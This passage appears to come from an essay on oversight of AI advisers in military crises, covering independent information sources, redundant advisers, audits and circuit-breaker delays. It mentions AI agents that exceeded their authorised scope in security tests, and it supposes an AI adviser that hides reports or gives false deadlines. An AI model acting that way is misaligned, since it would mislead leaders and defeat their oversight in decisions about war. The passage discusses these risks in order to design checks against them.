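These dangers are inferences about what such a system could do. The nearest evidence comes from the computer security tests in which AI agents exceeded their authorised scope. AI systems have not shown a consistent preference for war in simulated crises, and *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which the AI players at first avoided it. But a leader would find bad intentions harder to detect in software than in MacArthur, who announced his disagreements to the press.

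### Checks on an AI adviser

Leaders could keep some sources of information that do not pass through the AI, such as a direct line to the opponent, an ambassador's reports or an officer who looks at the raw radar data. In 1983 Petrov looked for visual confirmation of the launch his computer had reported. This check fails if the ambassador's staff and the radar officer use the same software to prepare their reports.

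A second adviser could also expose the first one's mistakes. If two AI systems each fail to recognise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will fail only 0.25 per cent of the time. If they were trained on the same data and have the same blind spots, that figure could be as high as 5 per cent. A human team is less likely to share an AI system's blind spots. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game at George Mason University in which a human council and an AI council responded separately to the same pressure from China. A leader could use a similar arrangement and treat disagreement as a reason to wait.

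Auditing AI advice is difficult. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) point out in *Integrators at war* that bad advice about starting a war is nearly impossible to prove wrong afterwards. If a leader strikes first because software predicted an attack, nobody can observe what the enemy would have done otherwise. Auditors could still check smaller things, such as which reports the software received but did not pass on, and whether the deadlines it gave were real. They could also test the software on past crises, although it may have learned how those ended.

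Slower procedures would give the other checks time to work. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes military "circuit breakers", modelled on the rules that halt trading when share prices move too fast. Under a treaty, AI systems on all sides would pause or reduce attacks if the fighting spread too quickly, while surveillance continued. The center acknowledges that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the pause, and that a battlefield, unlike a stock market, has no central authority.

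A government could slow down its own attacks without a treaty by requiring an hour's delay and a second source of information before any strike that was not immediate self-defence. This rule would have suited Kennedy's decision about the U-2, but it would not help a ship's crew when a missile is already heading towards the ship.
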